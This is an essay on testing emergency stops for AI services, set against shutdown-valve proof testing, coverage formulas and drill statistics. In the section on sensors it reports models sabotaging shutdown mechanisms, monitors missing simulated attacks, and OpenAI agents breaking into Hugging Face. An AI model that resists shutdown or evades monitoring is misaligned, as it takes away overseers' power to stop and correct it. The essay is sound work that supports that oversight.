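# Stop tests for distributed AI deployments: what a pass can and cannot establish

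## How a physical trip is tested, and what changes when the thing to be stopped is an AI service

A stop test is a deliberate attempt to halt a machine, plant or service to find out whether it would halt in an emergency. Refineries, chemical works and power stations routinely run such tests on emergency shutdown equipment, and safety regulators expect to see the results. The same question now arises for AI services. A large AI model runs on many servers, for customers who build their own products on it, and its developer may one day have to shut it down quickly because it is causing harm or because a government has ordered it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that AI companies have begun to build emergency stops, but that no single switch shuts a model off.

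Process engineers call an emergency stop a trip. A trip is an automatic or manual action that must bring a machine or plant to a predefined safe state and keep it there. For a furnace, a closed fuel valve is a safe state. Most of what people know about testing stops comes from such equipment, and only part of it applies to an AI service.

### The trip of a fuel valve

In a gas-fired furnace, for example, gas flows to the burner through a pipe fitted with a shutdown valve. While the furnace runs, compressed air pushes on a piston and holds the valve open against a strong spring. A small electrically operated valve, the solenoid, keeps the air in as long as current flows through its coil.

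Now suppose the flame goes out. Gas would go on pouring into the hot firebox, where it could explode. The trip prevents this in five steps:

1. A flame detector, the sensor, loses its signal.
2. The logic, a relay or a small dedicated computer, registers the lost flame and cuts the current to the solenoid.
3. The solenoid shifts and vents the compressed air.
4. The spring, with nothing left to oppose it, pushes the valve shut.
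5. Gas stops flowing to the burner.

The UK's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a trip in similar terms, as something that detects when equipment moves beyond safe limits and acts in time to keep it in a safe state or return it to one. HSE also advises against trips that reset themselves, unless the designer can justify it. If the flame detector recovers a minute later, the valve should stay shut until a person has checked the furnace and reset the trip.

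In this design, called de-energize-to-trip, electricity keeps the furnace running and losing it stops the furnace. A cut wire, blown fuse, dead power supply or burst air line shuts the valve, which exposes many faults in the trip's own equipment immediately rather than during an emergency. The drawback is an occasional false stop. The legal scholar Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that this arrangement is dominant practice in the process industry, although IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems, does not require it.

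HSE separates passive protection, such as closing off a line or removing power, from active protection, where something has to keep working, such as a pump that supplies emergency cooling or a system that injects a chemical to slow a reaction. Some hazards need active protection, which can fail if it loses its supply of electricity, air or water. The 2013 rail disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, which Perez recounts, shows how a stopped machine can start moving again when such a supply is lost. An engineer parked a loaded oil train on a slope, with too few hand brakes set to hold it on their own and with air brakes that a running locomotive kept supplied. Firefighters who came to put out a fire in the locomotive shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and forty-seven people died.

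An ordinary shutdown differs from a trip, even if both end with the same valve closed. Operators follow a written procedure, often over many hours, to cool and empty equipment in a set order. They do so because, as Perez explains, abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the release that the shutdown should prevent, since the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Machinery standards similarly distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing a machine to a controlled halt before cutting it. A trip has no time for the careful sequence, so its designers have to choose in advance an action that is safe to take abruptly. Shutting off the gas to a furnace is usually safe, but shutting off the cooling water to a reactor is not.

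### What a passed valve test establishes

A shutdown valve may stay open for years, during which a fault that would keep it from closing goes unnoticed. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of such a fault grows with the time since the last check. Plants therefore carry out proof tests, which are periodic tests meant to reveal failures that don't show in normal operation. On the furnace, technicians make the detector register a lost flame, watch the valve close and check that the gas has stopped.

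A pass on a physical trip test is good evidence, partly because the equipment has a single, well-known end state, with the valve shut and the flow at zero. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* lists ways a shutdown valve can fail: the solenoid may fail to vent, the valve may stick open, or it may close incompletely and let some fluid pass. The list also has a line for unknown failures. Each of the named faults leaves gas flowing after the trip, so the technician can catch any of them without knowing which one to look for.

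The technician also has a flow meter in the pipe, which plays no part in the trip and registers gas whether or not the logic sent its command. Without the meter, the technician would have only the control system's own record, which proves that step 2 happened but does not show whether steps 3 to 5 did. HSE similarly advises measuring the torque on a stirred reactor's agitator, because the speed of the shaft will not reveal that the blades have come off. US offshore regulators can require a more direct check. Under one rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the regulator may require an operator to confirm an underwater safety valve's closing time by sight, with a diver or a remotely operated vehicle.

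A physical trip also has a fixed boundary. Gas reaches the burner through one pipe, and the plant drawings show any bypass. Closing takes little time and can be timed with a stopwatch. Another offshore rule in the eCFR requires an oil or gas well's surface safety valve to close within 45 seconds after the automatic system detects an abnormal condition or someone operates the emergency shutdown. A second valve, below the surface, then has two more minutes to close.

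Finally, the hardware changes slowly. A valve that closed in a March test is the same valve in April, with slightly more wear. HSE expects plants to prevent unauthorized modifications and, after an authorized one, to verify that the safety function still works. A test result from last spring can therefore count as evidence about today.

Even so, a pass on a valve test has limits. HSE wants tests to run end to end, from sensor to valve, under the conditions expected in a real trip, but it concedes that some components cannot be tested this way without destroying them or endangering workers. Plants that can shut down only rarely may move the valve through just part of its travel, a partial-stroke test, which does not show whether the valve closes fully. A valve test also does not cover the people who have to carry out a manual trip. Before a toxic release killed four workers at DuPont's plant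 in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, the control room received high-pressure alarms, which staff attributed to a familiar, harmless problem. HSE gives one in ten as the typical assumption for the chance that an operator fails to take the right action when needed, even in a well-designed system.

### One request through an AI deployment

Suppose a travel agency's customer asks the agency's app to move a Thursday flight to Friday. The app passes the text to an agent, which is an AI model joined to a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and carries out the actions the model requests. The harness sends the text over the internet either to an interface where the model's developer sells access or to a cloud service that resells the model, such as Amazon's Bedrock.

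Both interfaces rely on inference servers, which hold a copy of the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and use them to compute a reply. The reply may be text for the customer or a request to use a tool, such as the airline's booking system. If it is a tool request, the harness makes the call, returns the result to the model and asks for the next step. A long task can repeat this loop many times. Caches store replies and permissions for reuse. The developer manages its own servers through a control plane, the systems that send them configuration, permissions and commands. If the developer has published the weights, copies also run on other people's machines and never contact the control plane.

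| Part | Who can stop it | What "stopped" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whoever holds a copy: the developer, and any cloud partner that hosts one | No server can load the model |
| Inference servers | The developer or the cloud partner, whichever runs them | The servers compute nothing more, including replies already under way |
| Developer's interface | The developer | Every new request gets a refusal |
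| Cloud partner's interface | The partner; the developer too, if their arrangement allows it | The partner refuses every new request in every region |
| Customer's application | The customer, here the travel agency | The app no longer calls the model (it may carry on with a different one) |
| Agent and harness | The firm that runs the harness, its hosting company, and the owners of the tools, who can withdraw access | No further tool calls, retries or queued jobs |
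| Caches | Whoever runs each cache | No saved reply or permission remains in use |
| Copies outside the developer's control | Each holder of a copy | Every holder has ceased to run the model, which nobody is in a position to confirm |

Perez divides a running agent somewhat differently, into six places where someone could halt it, and adds the processors and the electricity supply beneath the servers. Halting the agent at any one of them leaves something going. If someone stops the model from producing output, the harness may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. Shutting down the harness's server doesn't prevent someone from starting the harness again elsewhere. Shutting down the model's servers leaves the harness running, with its tool calls already sent. Cutting the electricity does not recall messages and orders that have gone out, and it may corrupt the logs that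 investigators would need. Perez offers this as a schematic, has not run an experiment, and says the six sites are not exhaustive. The argument depends on little more than the fact that the harness and the model ordinarily run on different companies' servers.

Ansari (2026) starts from the same division of roles in *Beyond Training*, a survey of twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a trained model. The developer who trains a model is often not the company that serves it, and neither of them is the user. Cloud providers, agent platforms and model marketplaces operate in between. Based on documentation from four vendors, Ansari judges that fifteen of the twenty mechanisms already have a commercial technical basis, but adds that this readiness assumes the company serving the model cooperates. It largely excludes models that people run on their own hardware.

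The software firm MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or a whole company account. A successful demonstration of any one of these stops would be a pass, but each pass would cover a different scope.

### Plant and service compared

**End state.** The furnace has only one possible end state after a stop, but the travel request has at least two. If the stop command arrives after the agent has cancelled the Thursday ticket but before it has bought the Friday one, an immediate halt leaves the customer without a flight. If the harness finishes the purchase first, the agent keeps acting after the stop command. A developer could defend either as the safe state, but has to choose one before a test can pass or fail. The EU's AI Act requires that people can bring high-risk systems to a halt "in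 a safe state" but does not define the phrase.

A stop has to be confirmed by something independent of the system that carried it out. When an engineer disables a model, the developer's console will show it as disabled, just as the furnace logic records that it cut the current. Independent confirmation has to come from test requests sent from ordinary customer accounts to both the developer and the cloud partner and, for the agent, from the airline's own booking records. Several sources are needed because the traffic doesn't all pass through one point where a single meter could measure it.

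Pipework fixes a furnace's boundary, but the boundary of an AI service shifts with contracts and customers' choices. A developer may also be unable to draw the boundary where it needs to. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality, which a US directive required.

An AI service has no single closing time as a valve does. Its interface may refuse new requests within seconds of a command, but an agent with a long queue of jobs could go on for hours, and a cached reply lasts for its time to live, the period for which the copy stays valid. People also take time to respond. Under the response system that OpenAI set up after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and responders must then pause the activity unless they identify a false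 alarm within 30 minutes. An offshore valve is allowed only 45 seconds, but its logic just compares a reading with a number, while the responders have to make a judgment. One useful requirement in Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard of 2022, quoted by Perez, is that developers describe the support for turning features off and how long this takes to reach every endpoint.

Between one stop test and the next, a developer may replace the model version, the server software and the rules that route requests. A customer may connect its agent to a new tool in an afternoon without telling the developer. Plants manage such changes with change-control procedures, which an AI developer could adopt for its own systems but could hardly impose on every customer. Test results therefore go out of date fastest for the parts of the deployment that customers control.

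**Loss of signal.** Operators of large online services, unlike the furnace's designers, commonly design them to keep running if the control plane fails. The servers carry on with the last configuration they received, because customers want the service to survive such faults. The closest AI equivalent of de-energize-to-trip is a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that work only while they hold a valid authorization. Axios reports that versions of this technology already exist and that the think tank believes they would need hardening against determined attempts to get round them.

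**Sensor.** A flame detector only has to detect whether a flame is present. The monitors that would trigger a stop of an AI agent have to recognize misbehaviour in text and actions, and they miss a good deal of it. For its Claude Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic reported that half of 40 simulated attacks escaped its monitoring in all ten trials, and that the monitoring caught only eight of the 40 every time. The attacks were specially designed, so these figures don't show how often the monitoring would miss an ordinary fault. A stop test that begins when an engineer presses the button starts at step 2 of the furnace sequence, so it doesn't show whether the monitor would detect the problem. HSE's advice to test from end to end would extend the test back to the monitor.

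An AI model, unlike a valve, may act to prevent its own shutdown. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97 percent of runs. The same article cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which models resisted shutdown about 16 percent of the time, so the experimenters' setup probably explains much of the higher figure. Perez also points out that a model only produces output, and that the harness acting on it is conventional software. Revoking the agent's credentials or closing its accounts therefore works whatever the model has written, provided the agent cannot alter those controls. Process plants have also faced adversaries, though human ones. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers.

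### The stop claim

In the furnace, the pipework and the valve's specification determine most of these matters before anyone runs a test. For an AI service, someone has to write them down as a stop claim, which is the statement that a test should support. A stop claim has four parts.

- **Boundary:** the line around everything that the claim says will stop. "Model X on the developer's own interface" is one boundary, and adding the cloud partners makes a much larger one.
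- **End state:** the condition inside the boundary once the stop has worked, and how long that condition lasts. It has to settle the fate of work in flight, meaning the requests, tool calls, queued jobs and transactions that began before the stop and have not finished. They may end at once, run to completion or go into reverse.
- **Time limit:** the longest permissible gap between the start of the clock and the end state. The start needs stating too, since a clock that begins at the command leaves out however long detection and the decision took.
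- **Conditions:** the circumstances in which the claim holds, such as traffic levels, the staff on duty, a working control plane and the cooperation of partners. Ansari takes the same approach to control mechanisms in general, rating each one against a named kind of adversary. A block that stops an ordinary customer may do nothing about a hosting company that goes on serving the model while it reports the opposite.

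A complete claim about the furnace trip fits in one sentence: within ten seconds of losing the flame, the valve cuts off all gas to the burner and keeps it off until someone resets the trip, at any supply pressure up to the design limit. A single test at ordinary pressure supports everything except the pressure range, which needs a further test or an argument.

Suppose an AI developer runs a stop test. At ten o'clock an engineer disables model X through the control plane. Twenty test accounts in different countries have been sending the developer's interface one short question every second. Within forty seconds all of them are getting refusals, and the refusals continue for the next hour. The developer could base two different claims on this result.

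The test closely fits the modest claim that, within a minute of the command and under normal traffic, the developer's interface refuses every new request for model X and keeps refusing for at least an hour. The probes were new requests sent to that interface from outside the developer's systems. Twenty accounts may not represent all customers, since some large ones may have dedicated servers or special permissions, but testing more accounts of the right kind would resolve this.

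The stronger claim is that all activity by model X stops within a minute of the command. The same log contains almost no evidence for this. Every probe was a new, short question, so none could show whether the servers kept writing a long reply that began just before ten, or whether the travel agency's harness bought the Friday ticket at five past ten. Nobody probed the cloud partner or checked the agency's app for saved answers. No test on the developer's interface can show whether a copy of the weights that somebody downloaded last year is still running.

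If the interface had gone on answering new questions, both claims would have failed, because answering a question is activity by the model. A failed test can therefore refute the ambitious claim, but a pass leaves it open. Someone could easily report this test as "we switched the model off and it worked", which a listener will naturally take to mean the ambitious claim.

To support more of that claim, the developer has to add a check for each part of the deployment that the claim covers. An account with the cloud partner would show whether resale had stopped. To test the agent, the developer could start a booking just before the command and then read the airline's records. Asking the agency's app a question it answered yesterday would show whether it was still serving cached answers. No such check exists for downloaded weights, so if model X is openly available, the developer has to leave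 those copies outside the boundary and say so.

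## Partial-stroke valve tests and the calculation of test coverage

The surest way to test a shutdown valve is to close it, but that stops the plant. Refineries and chemical works may run for years between planned shutdowns, and every extra shutdown reduces production. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a set of university lecture slides, point out that shutting down and restarting a plant also always carries some additional risk. Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, include fire and toxic-gas detectors among the devices that cannot be fully tested, because only an actual fire or gas release would reproduce the real conditions.

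Many plants therefore move the valve partway while the process keeps running. On the gas-fired furnace, a technician would cut the current to the solenoid until the valve had moved 5 to 20 percent of its travel, then restore it to reopen the valve. The change in gas flow hardly affects the burner.

*An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes* (Kriescher, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Swansea University, describes the risks of the test itself. If the technician holds the switch too long, or the solenoid fails to reset, the valve closes completely and shuts down the plant. Some plants fit a mechanical stop to limit the valve's travel, but the valve can't close in an emergency while the stop is in place.

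### What a partial stroke reveals

A partial stroke reveals the following faults:

- The valve has stuck in the open position, for example because its stem has seized.
- The solenoid fails to vent the air, so the spring cannot move the valve.
- The valve starts to move later than it should.

It does not reveal these:

- The valve starts to close but jams before the end of its travel.
- The valve closes but leaks, because its seat (the surface it seals against) has worn or corroded.
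- The valve takes too long over its full travel. Timing the first fifth of the movement gives a hint of this, but no more.

In *Reliability modeling of subsea SISs partial testing subject to delayed restoration*, a study of safety systems on the seabed, Wu, Zhang and colleagues see partial strokes as a supplement to full tests, not a replacement for them. Partial strokes spare the valve some wear, since a full closure puts more stress on the seat.

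### The formula

Engineers summarize the benefit of a partial test in one number, its proof-test coverage, which is the share of dangerous hidden failures that the test would reveal. They then use it to calculate the valve's average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the valve will not work if an emergency arrives at a random moment:

PFDavg = C × λ × Tp/2 + (1 − C) × λ × Tf/2

- **PFDavg** is the average probability of failure on demand.
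- **λ** (lambda) is the rate at which dangerous hidden failures occur. A rate of 0.02 a year means one such failure every fifty years, on average.
- **C** is the coverage of the partial test, between 0 and 1.
- **Tp** is the time between partial tests.
- **Tf** is the time between full tests, which in this formula find every fault.

To see where the formula comes from, take a valve with λ = 0.02 a year that technicians only ever test fully, every four years. Just after a test, the chance that the valve is broken is zero. A year later it is about 2 percent, and just before the next test it is about 8 percent. The chance rises in almost a straight line, so its average over the four years is half the final value, or 4 percent. That is λ × Tf/2. (The exact curve bends slightly and gives 3.9 percent.)

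A partial test can find a fraction C of the faults. These stay hidden only until the next partial test, after a short interval Tp, while the others stay hidden until the next full test, after Tf. The formula averages each group's probability of failure over its own interval and adds the two averages.

If C is 0.7 and technicians run a partial test every month, the findable faults contribute 0.7 × 0.02 × (1/12)/2, or about 0.0006. The others contribute 0.3 × 0.02 × 4/2, or 0.012. The total is about 0.0126, less than a third of the 0.04 that full tests alone would give.

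| Partial tests (full test every four years) | Contribution of faults a partial test can find | Contribution of faults only a full test can find | PFDavg |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.040 |
| Yearly | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Monthly | 0.0006 | 0.012 | 0.0126 |
| Hourly | less than 0.000001 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The first partial tests lower the total considerably, but it then levels off at 0.012 because partial tests do not reduce the third column, however frequent they are. One full test a year, with no partial tests, would give 0.01, which is lower than the total for even the hourly program.

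That floor can decide whether a plant meets its safety target. The international standards for these systems sort safety functions into safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers average probabilities of failure from 0.1 down to 0.01, and level 2 covers those from 0.01 down to 0.001. The example valve stays in the level 1 range however often technicians move it partway. A full test every three years instead of four would bring it to about 0.0096, just inside the level 2 range. But the failure probabilities of the sensor and the logic count toward the same limit, and this would leave almost no room for them.

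HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* works through a similar case, giving a rate for each valve fault it lists. The figures are illustrative, and HSE warns readers not to use them for real valves. A partial stroke finds a solenoid that fails to vent (0.005 a year) and a valve that sticks open (0.004). It does not find a valve that fails to close fully (0.001) or unknown failures (0.006). The total is 0.016 a year, so with one full test every four years the average probability of failure is 0.032. Adding partial strokes every three months lowers it to 0.015. Hourly partial strokes would lower it only to 0.014.

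Coverage in HSE's example is 0.009/0.016, or 56 percent. Failures listed as unknown make up six-sevenths of what the partial test misses, so most of the floor comes from faults that nobody has identified.

HSE's calculation also requires emergencies to be much rarer than tests, because a proof test is useful only if it finds a fault before an emergency exposes it. With partial testing, HSE compares the rate of emergencies with the interval between full tests. In the example, the valve should be needed in an emergency considerably less often than once in four years, even though technicians move it every three months.

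### Where the coverage figure comes from

Coverage can't be measured directly, so Rausand and Lundteigen estimate it from a list of failure modes. They give each mode a weight, which is its share of all dangerous hidden failures, and estimate the fraction of that mode's failures a partial stroke would reveal. The weights come from OREDA, an industry handbook of reliability data, combined with expert judgment.

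| Failure | Share of dangerous hidden failures | Revealed by a partial stroke | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not start to close | 32% | 100% | 32% |
| Starts but stops short | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Starts late | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Travels too slowly | 24% | 70% | 16.8% |
| Leaks slightly when closed | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Leaks badly when closed | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 64.8% |

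The calculation then multiplies the total by a factor for how trustworthy the test is, since a faulty position indicator can show a movement that never happened. In the example, this factor is 0.89, based on a checklist of ten questions, such as whether anyone has verified the position indicators. The coverage comes to about 58 percent. A "no" on the checklist still earns about half the credit, so a plant that answered "no" to every question would keep about half of its coverage.

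Many analysts skip this work and use a rule of thumb. The engineering consultancy Kenexis suggests 70 percent coverage for typical service, 60 percent for severe conditions such as corrosive fluids, and 80 percent for very clean ones. Kenexis says the figures vary because coverage depends on the valve's surroundings as well as on the valve, so a manufacturer cannot simply state it in a data sheet.

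Coverage can also be estimated from test records. Brissaud and colleagues used records from oxygen sensors that had a partial check every three months and a full test once a year. Across 96 sensor-years, the partial checks found 16 failures and the full tests found another 35, which gives the partial checks a coverage of 31 percent. But the last partial check each year took place in the ninth month, so the full test also found later failures that a partial check would have detected. Scaling the 16 failures up by 12/9 to correct for this gives a coverage of 42 percent. This method doesn't require experts to guess about failure modes, but it works only because the sensors also had full tests, which revealed the other 35 failures.

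The same dependence affects Kriescher's field data on 387 emergency shutdown valves over about 54 million operating hours. The records gave a coverage of 81 to 87 percent for a full stroke without a leak test. But most of the companies Kriescher contacted never test for leaks, so their records may omit leaking valves. If leaks are missing from the records, the calculated coverage of a test that can't find them will be too high.

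The thesis also calculates coverage from expert data in two ways, with the conventional component-by-component table and with a fuzzy inference system, which uses if-then rules to convert rough ratings such as "low" and "very high" into numbers. The two methods differed by at most 3 percentage points for full strokes and by up to 22 for partial strokes. The 22-point gap came from one dataset, under the assumption that a partial stroke has a 70 to 80 percent chance of revealing the failures it can partly detect. When Kriescher lowered that chance to 50 percent, the largest gap fell to 6 points.

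The fuzzy system's results for partial strokes changed more than that, from 54 to 80 percent under the first assumption to 36 to 44 percent under the second. Kriescher considers the higher set overly optimistic, since some of its figures came within a percentage point of those for a full stroke. The fuzzy system was built to reproduce the conventional table, so agreement between the two is weak evidence about real valves. The comparison does show that a partial-stroke figure depends strongly on one assumed probability.

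Published estimates for full strokes vary widely too, from 35 to 90 percent, partly because the lowest figures include a requirement that the valve seal tightly. All of these figures assume that the technician does the test properly. Four experts Kriescher consulted put the chance of an error at about 1 percent with a good procedure and a competent tester, and at about 35 percent with a poor procedure, bad conditions and inadequate training.

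A full-stroke test is not perfect either, and assuming it is can badly distort the result. Stewart (2017), in *Are Your Safety Instrumented Systems Proof Tests Effective?*, calculated the risk reduction from one safety function over a 25-year life, first with perfect tests and then with test coverage of 90 percent for the sensor and 70 percent for the valve. The first calculation overstated the risk reduction by a factor of 8.5. Stewart attributes this to coverage, but the second calculation also used less favorable assumptions about maintenance and test duration, which may account for part of the difference.

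Full-stroke coverage can fall even when testing improves. The safety consultancy exida gives the example of a ball valve with 1,980 FIT of dangerous hidden failures. One FIT is one failure in a billion operating hours, so this is about 0.017 failures a year. A full stroke reveals 60 percent of them and leaves 792 FIT hidden. If the plant adds regular partial strokes, these catch 880 FIT, mostly valves that have stuck, and leave 1,100 FIT for the full stroke to test. The full stroke still leaves 792 FIT hidden, so it finds only 308 FIT and its coverage drops to 28 percent. The valve is safer and the full stroke is as good as before, but a plant that reported only the percentage would appear to have got worse, so the 792 FIT is the more useful number.

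The coverage figure matters most when a plant uses partial strokes to save money. Rausand and Lundteigen describe two strategies: adding partial strokes to the existing schedule, which makes the valve safer, or using them to justify less frequent full tests at the same calculated probability of failure. With the earlier example's coverage of 0.7 and monthly partial strokes, a plant could extend the interval between full tests from four years to thirteen and still calculate a probability of failure of 0.04. If the true coverage were 44 percent, as exida's figures imply for its valve, the real probability would be about 0.07, and the plant would not find out until the full test at thirteen years, unless the valve had to close before then.

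### A coverage figure for an AI stop

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares an AI shutdown with the systems that halt refineries and chemical plants. AI developers could also try to use the coverage calculation, because they have the same reason as plant operators to run partial tests. Turning a model off for every customer is expensive and could disrupt services that depend on it.

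Suppose the developer of model X runs a drill every Wednesday morning. An engineer who has known about it for days disables the model in one data-center region for ten minutes, and test accounts with ordinary access keys check that the developer's interface refuses their requests. The table lists ways a real worldwide stop could fail and how much of each this drill would reveal. The three right-hand columns give invented shares of all failures for each type, based on a middle, an optimistic and a pessimistic guess.

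| What goes wrong | Would the drill reveal it? | Share revealed | Middle | Hopeful | Gloomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers ignore the stop command | Yes | 100% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Some customers' access keys still work | Partly: it tries only ordinary keys | 50% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| The operator on duty has no authority to stop the model | Partly: it shows that one engineer's account can | 50% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
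| The command misses a region | No | 0% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Nobody notifies the cloud partner | No | 0% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| An agent still holds credentials for its tools | No | 0% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| Something not on this list | No | 0% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| **Coverage of the drill** | | | **35%** | **65%** | **15%** |

The drill gets half credit for the operator because permission in the software is only part of the authority to stop a system. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer can stop a model embedded in business software. Managers settle that question before a scheduled drill, but in a real emergency at three in the morning, the engineer on duty might have the right permissions and still spend an hour looking for someone to approve the stop.

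The cloud partner gets its own row because it has its own steps for withdrawing a model, and a drill on the developer's interface tests none of them. Ansari defines an off-switch as a set of documented procedures for slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version and, in a catastrophe, shutting down the whole platform. Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer only part of that, through different procedures. Some of these, such as OpenAI's advance notice before it retires a model, suit a planned withdrawal better than an emergency.

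An agent needs a row because its tools accept its credentials even if the model has stopped answering. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a shutdown controller that looks up what each agent has started, cancels the tasks, disables the schedules and revokes access, but warns that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal and technical proposal, would tie all sub-agents' credentials to the original grant of authority, so that revoking the grant invalidates them all. A developer with such a system could add it to the Wednesday drill by revoking one test agent's authority and then trying its sub-agents' credentials. Testing a single agent may not be enough, though. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion piece in Homeland Security Newswire, calls for drills that cover agents working together.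 It cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, during which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another although they were meant to work separately.

The developer could raise the drill's coverage by also asking the cloud partner to withdraw the model in one region and checking the withdrawal with an account there. The partner's row would then count in full, and the middle figure would rise from 35 to 45 percent.

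Under the formula, the average probability of failure is always at least (1 − C) times what it would be with full stops alone, whatever the failure rate and however often the drill runs. At 35 percent coverage, even hourly drills could remove at most 35 percent of the risk. If a developer never stops the whole service, Tf is undefined, and the chance of a hidden fault among the uncovered rows keeps rising for as long as the service runs.

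### Where the valve calculation breaks down

The three coverage figures in the table come from the same drill, and an honest engineer could defend any of them, because there is nothing to check the weights against. Valve engineers can check theirs against published data. The *PDS Data Handbook* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, lists failure rates for safety equipment, defines what counts as a failure and where each piece of equipment begins and ends, and assesses how uncertain the data are. Even so, Kriescher found that the rates for a shutdown valve range from about 200 to 2,500 FIT (failures per billion hours), depending on the database.

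No comparable public handbook seems to exist for AI stops, and building one would take a long time. Kriescher's records cover 54 million valve-hours, or more than 6,000 years of operation, across hundreds of similar valves. An AI service that has run for five years provides five years of experience with a single stop system, which its engineers have probably rebuilt several times.

The list of failures is also much less settled for an AI deployment than for a valve. The oil and gas industry has a standard set of codes for valve failures, and three of them (failure to close, slow operation and leakage when closed) accounted for about 93 percent of the failures in a set of HSE records on offshore pipeline valves. The seven rows for model X are one possible list. Another engineer might split the cloud partner row into four separate failures, or add saved answers that an app keeps showing after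 the stop, and either change would alter the coverage figure even if the drill stayed the same.

A more basic problem is that the formula treats λ as a constant failure rate. This works for valves because rust, dirt and wear produce faults fairly steadily, so a valve is a little more likely to be broken each month. Wu and colleagues question this assumption for old subsea equipment, which fails faster as it ages, and adjust the mathematics accordingly. Software does not wear out, so a stop command that works on Monday will still work on Tuesday if nothing changes. It may fail on Wednesday because somebody released a new version of the permissions system.

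The calculation could count releases instead of years. If one release in a thousand broke the stop in a way that only a full test would reveal, and 200 releases went out between full tests, the average chance of a broken stop would be roughly one in ten. But this treats all releases as equally risky, when a rewrite of the system that distributes commands is much more likely to break the stop than a change to the wording of an error message. Releases by customers or cloud partners may also be missing from the developer's count.

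Process engineers do not put a probability on mistakes in design and software, even in their own plants. The clause of IEC 61511 that Kenexis quotes bases the calculation on random hardware faults. Brissaud and colleagues explain that those mistakes come under separate requirements about how engineers develop and check a system. An AI stop consists almost entirely of software, permissions and human procedures, so the formula leaves out nearly everything in the table for model X.

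Faults shared between regions cause a further difficulty. Plants often fit two shutdown valves in the same pipe, so that either can stop the flow. If each valve has λ = 0.02 and a full test every four years, and they fail independently, the chance that both are broken averages about 0.002. Rausand and Lundteigen add a term for common-cause failures, such as bad air that jams both valves. If one failure in ten has a common cause, the average chance nearly triples to about 0.006, and most of that comes from the common-cause term.

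Stopping an AI service that runs in several regions is harder than shutting a line with paired valves, because every region has to stop. If a model runs in twenty regions, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of ignoring the command, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one will keep running. In practice the regions usually run the same software and take commands from the same control plane, so a single fault could leave the model running in all twenty. The Wednesday drill would catch such a fault if it were already present in the drilled region, but not if it appears only when the control plane is overloaded or down. That can happen in a large cloud outage, and an emergency may well come at such a time.

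### The untested remainder

Without a usable λ or agreed weights, a developer that announces "70 percent coverage" for its drill tells the public very little. The distinction between covered and uncovered faults still applies, because it depends only on what the drill physically does. After a year of Wednesday drills, model X's developer has 52 passes and good reason to expect that the servers in that region carry out the command, but it has learned nothing about the cloud partner. HSE likewise concludes from its valve that however well a plant tests one part of the system, the untested parts eventually dominate the failure rate.

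An AI developer should therefore run the 53rd drill under new conditions. The developer could hold it in another region, at night, with an engineer who hasn't had a week's notice, or with the cloud partner taking part. Releases introduce faults, so the old drill is still worth repeating after each change to the stop system, when it has a real chance of finding one. Instead of a percentage, the developer could publish a list of the rows that no drill has covered, which outsiders can check and dispute.

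The oxygen sensors suggest how a developer might eventually replace the invented weights. Whenever it has to stop the whole service, its engineers could record every fault the stop reveals and compare the count with what the drills found over the same period. If a year of drills had found 6 faults and the full stop found another 14, the drills' coverage would be about 30 percent. A figure from one such count would be rough and would go out of date as the software changed, but it would be based on actual faults, unlike the three columns for model X.

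## How much confidence a run of passed tests gives

Model X's 52 passed Wednesday drills don't rule out even the faults that such a drill can reveal. A stop that fails one time in fifty would pass all 52 drills about a third of the time.

### The bound for a run without failures

Suppose a stop fails with probability p whenever someone tries it, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance of a pass is 1 − p, and the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run of passes would be a remarkable coincidence. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of such a run drops to 5 percent:

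(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Passes in a row, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure probability | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.0% |

A single pass proves very little, because a stop that fails 19 times in 20 still passes one time in 20. After n passes and no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n if n is more than a few dozen. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The 52 Wednesday drills give a limit of about 5.6 percent.

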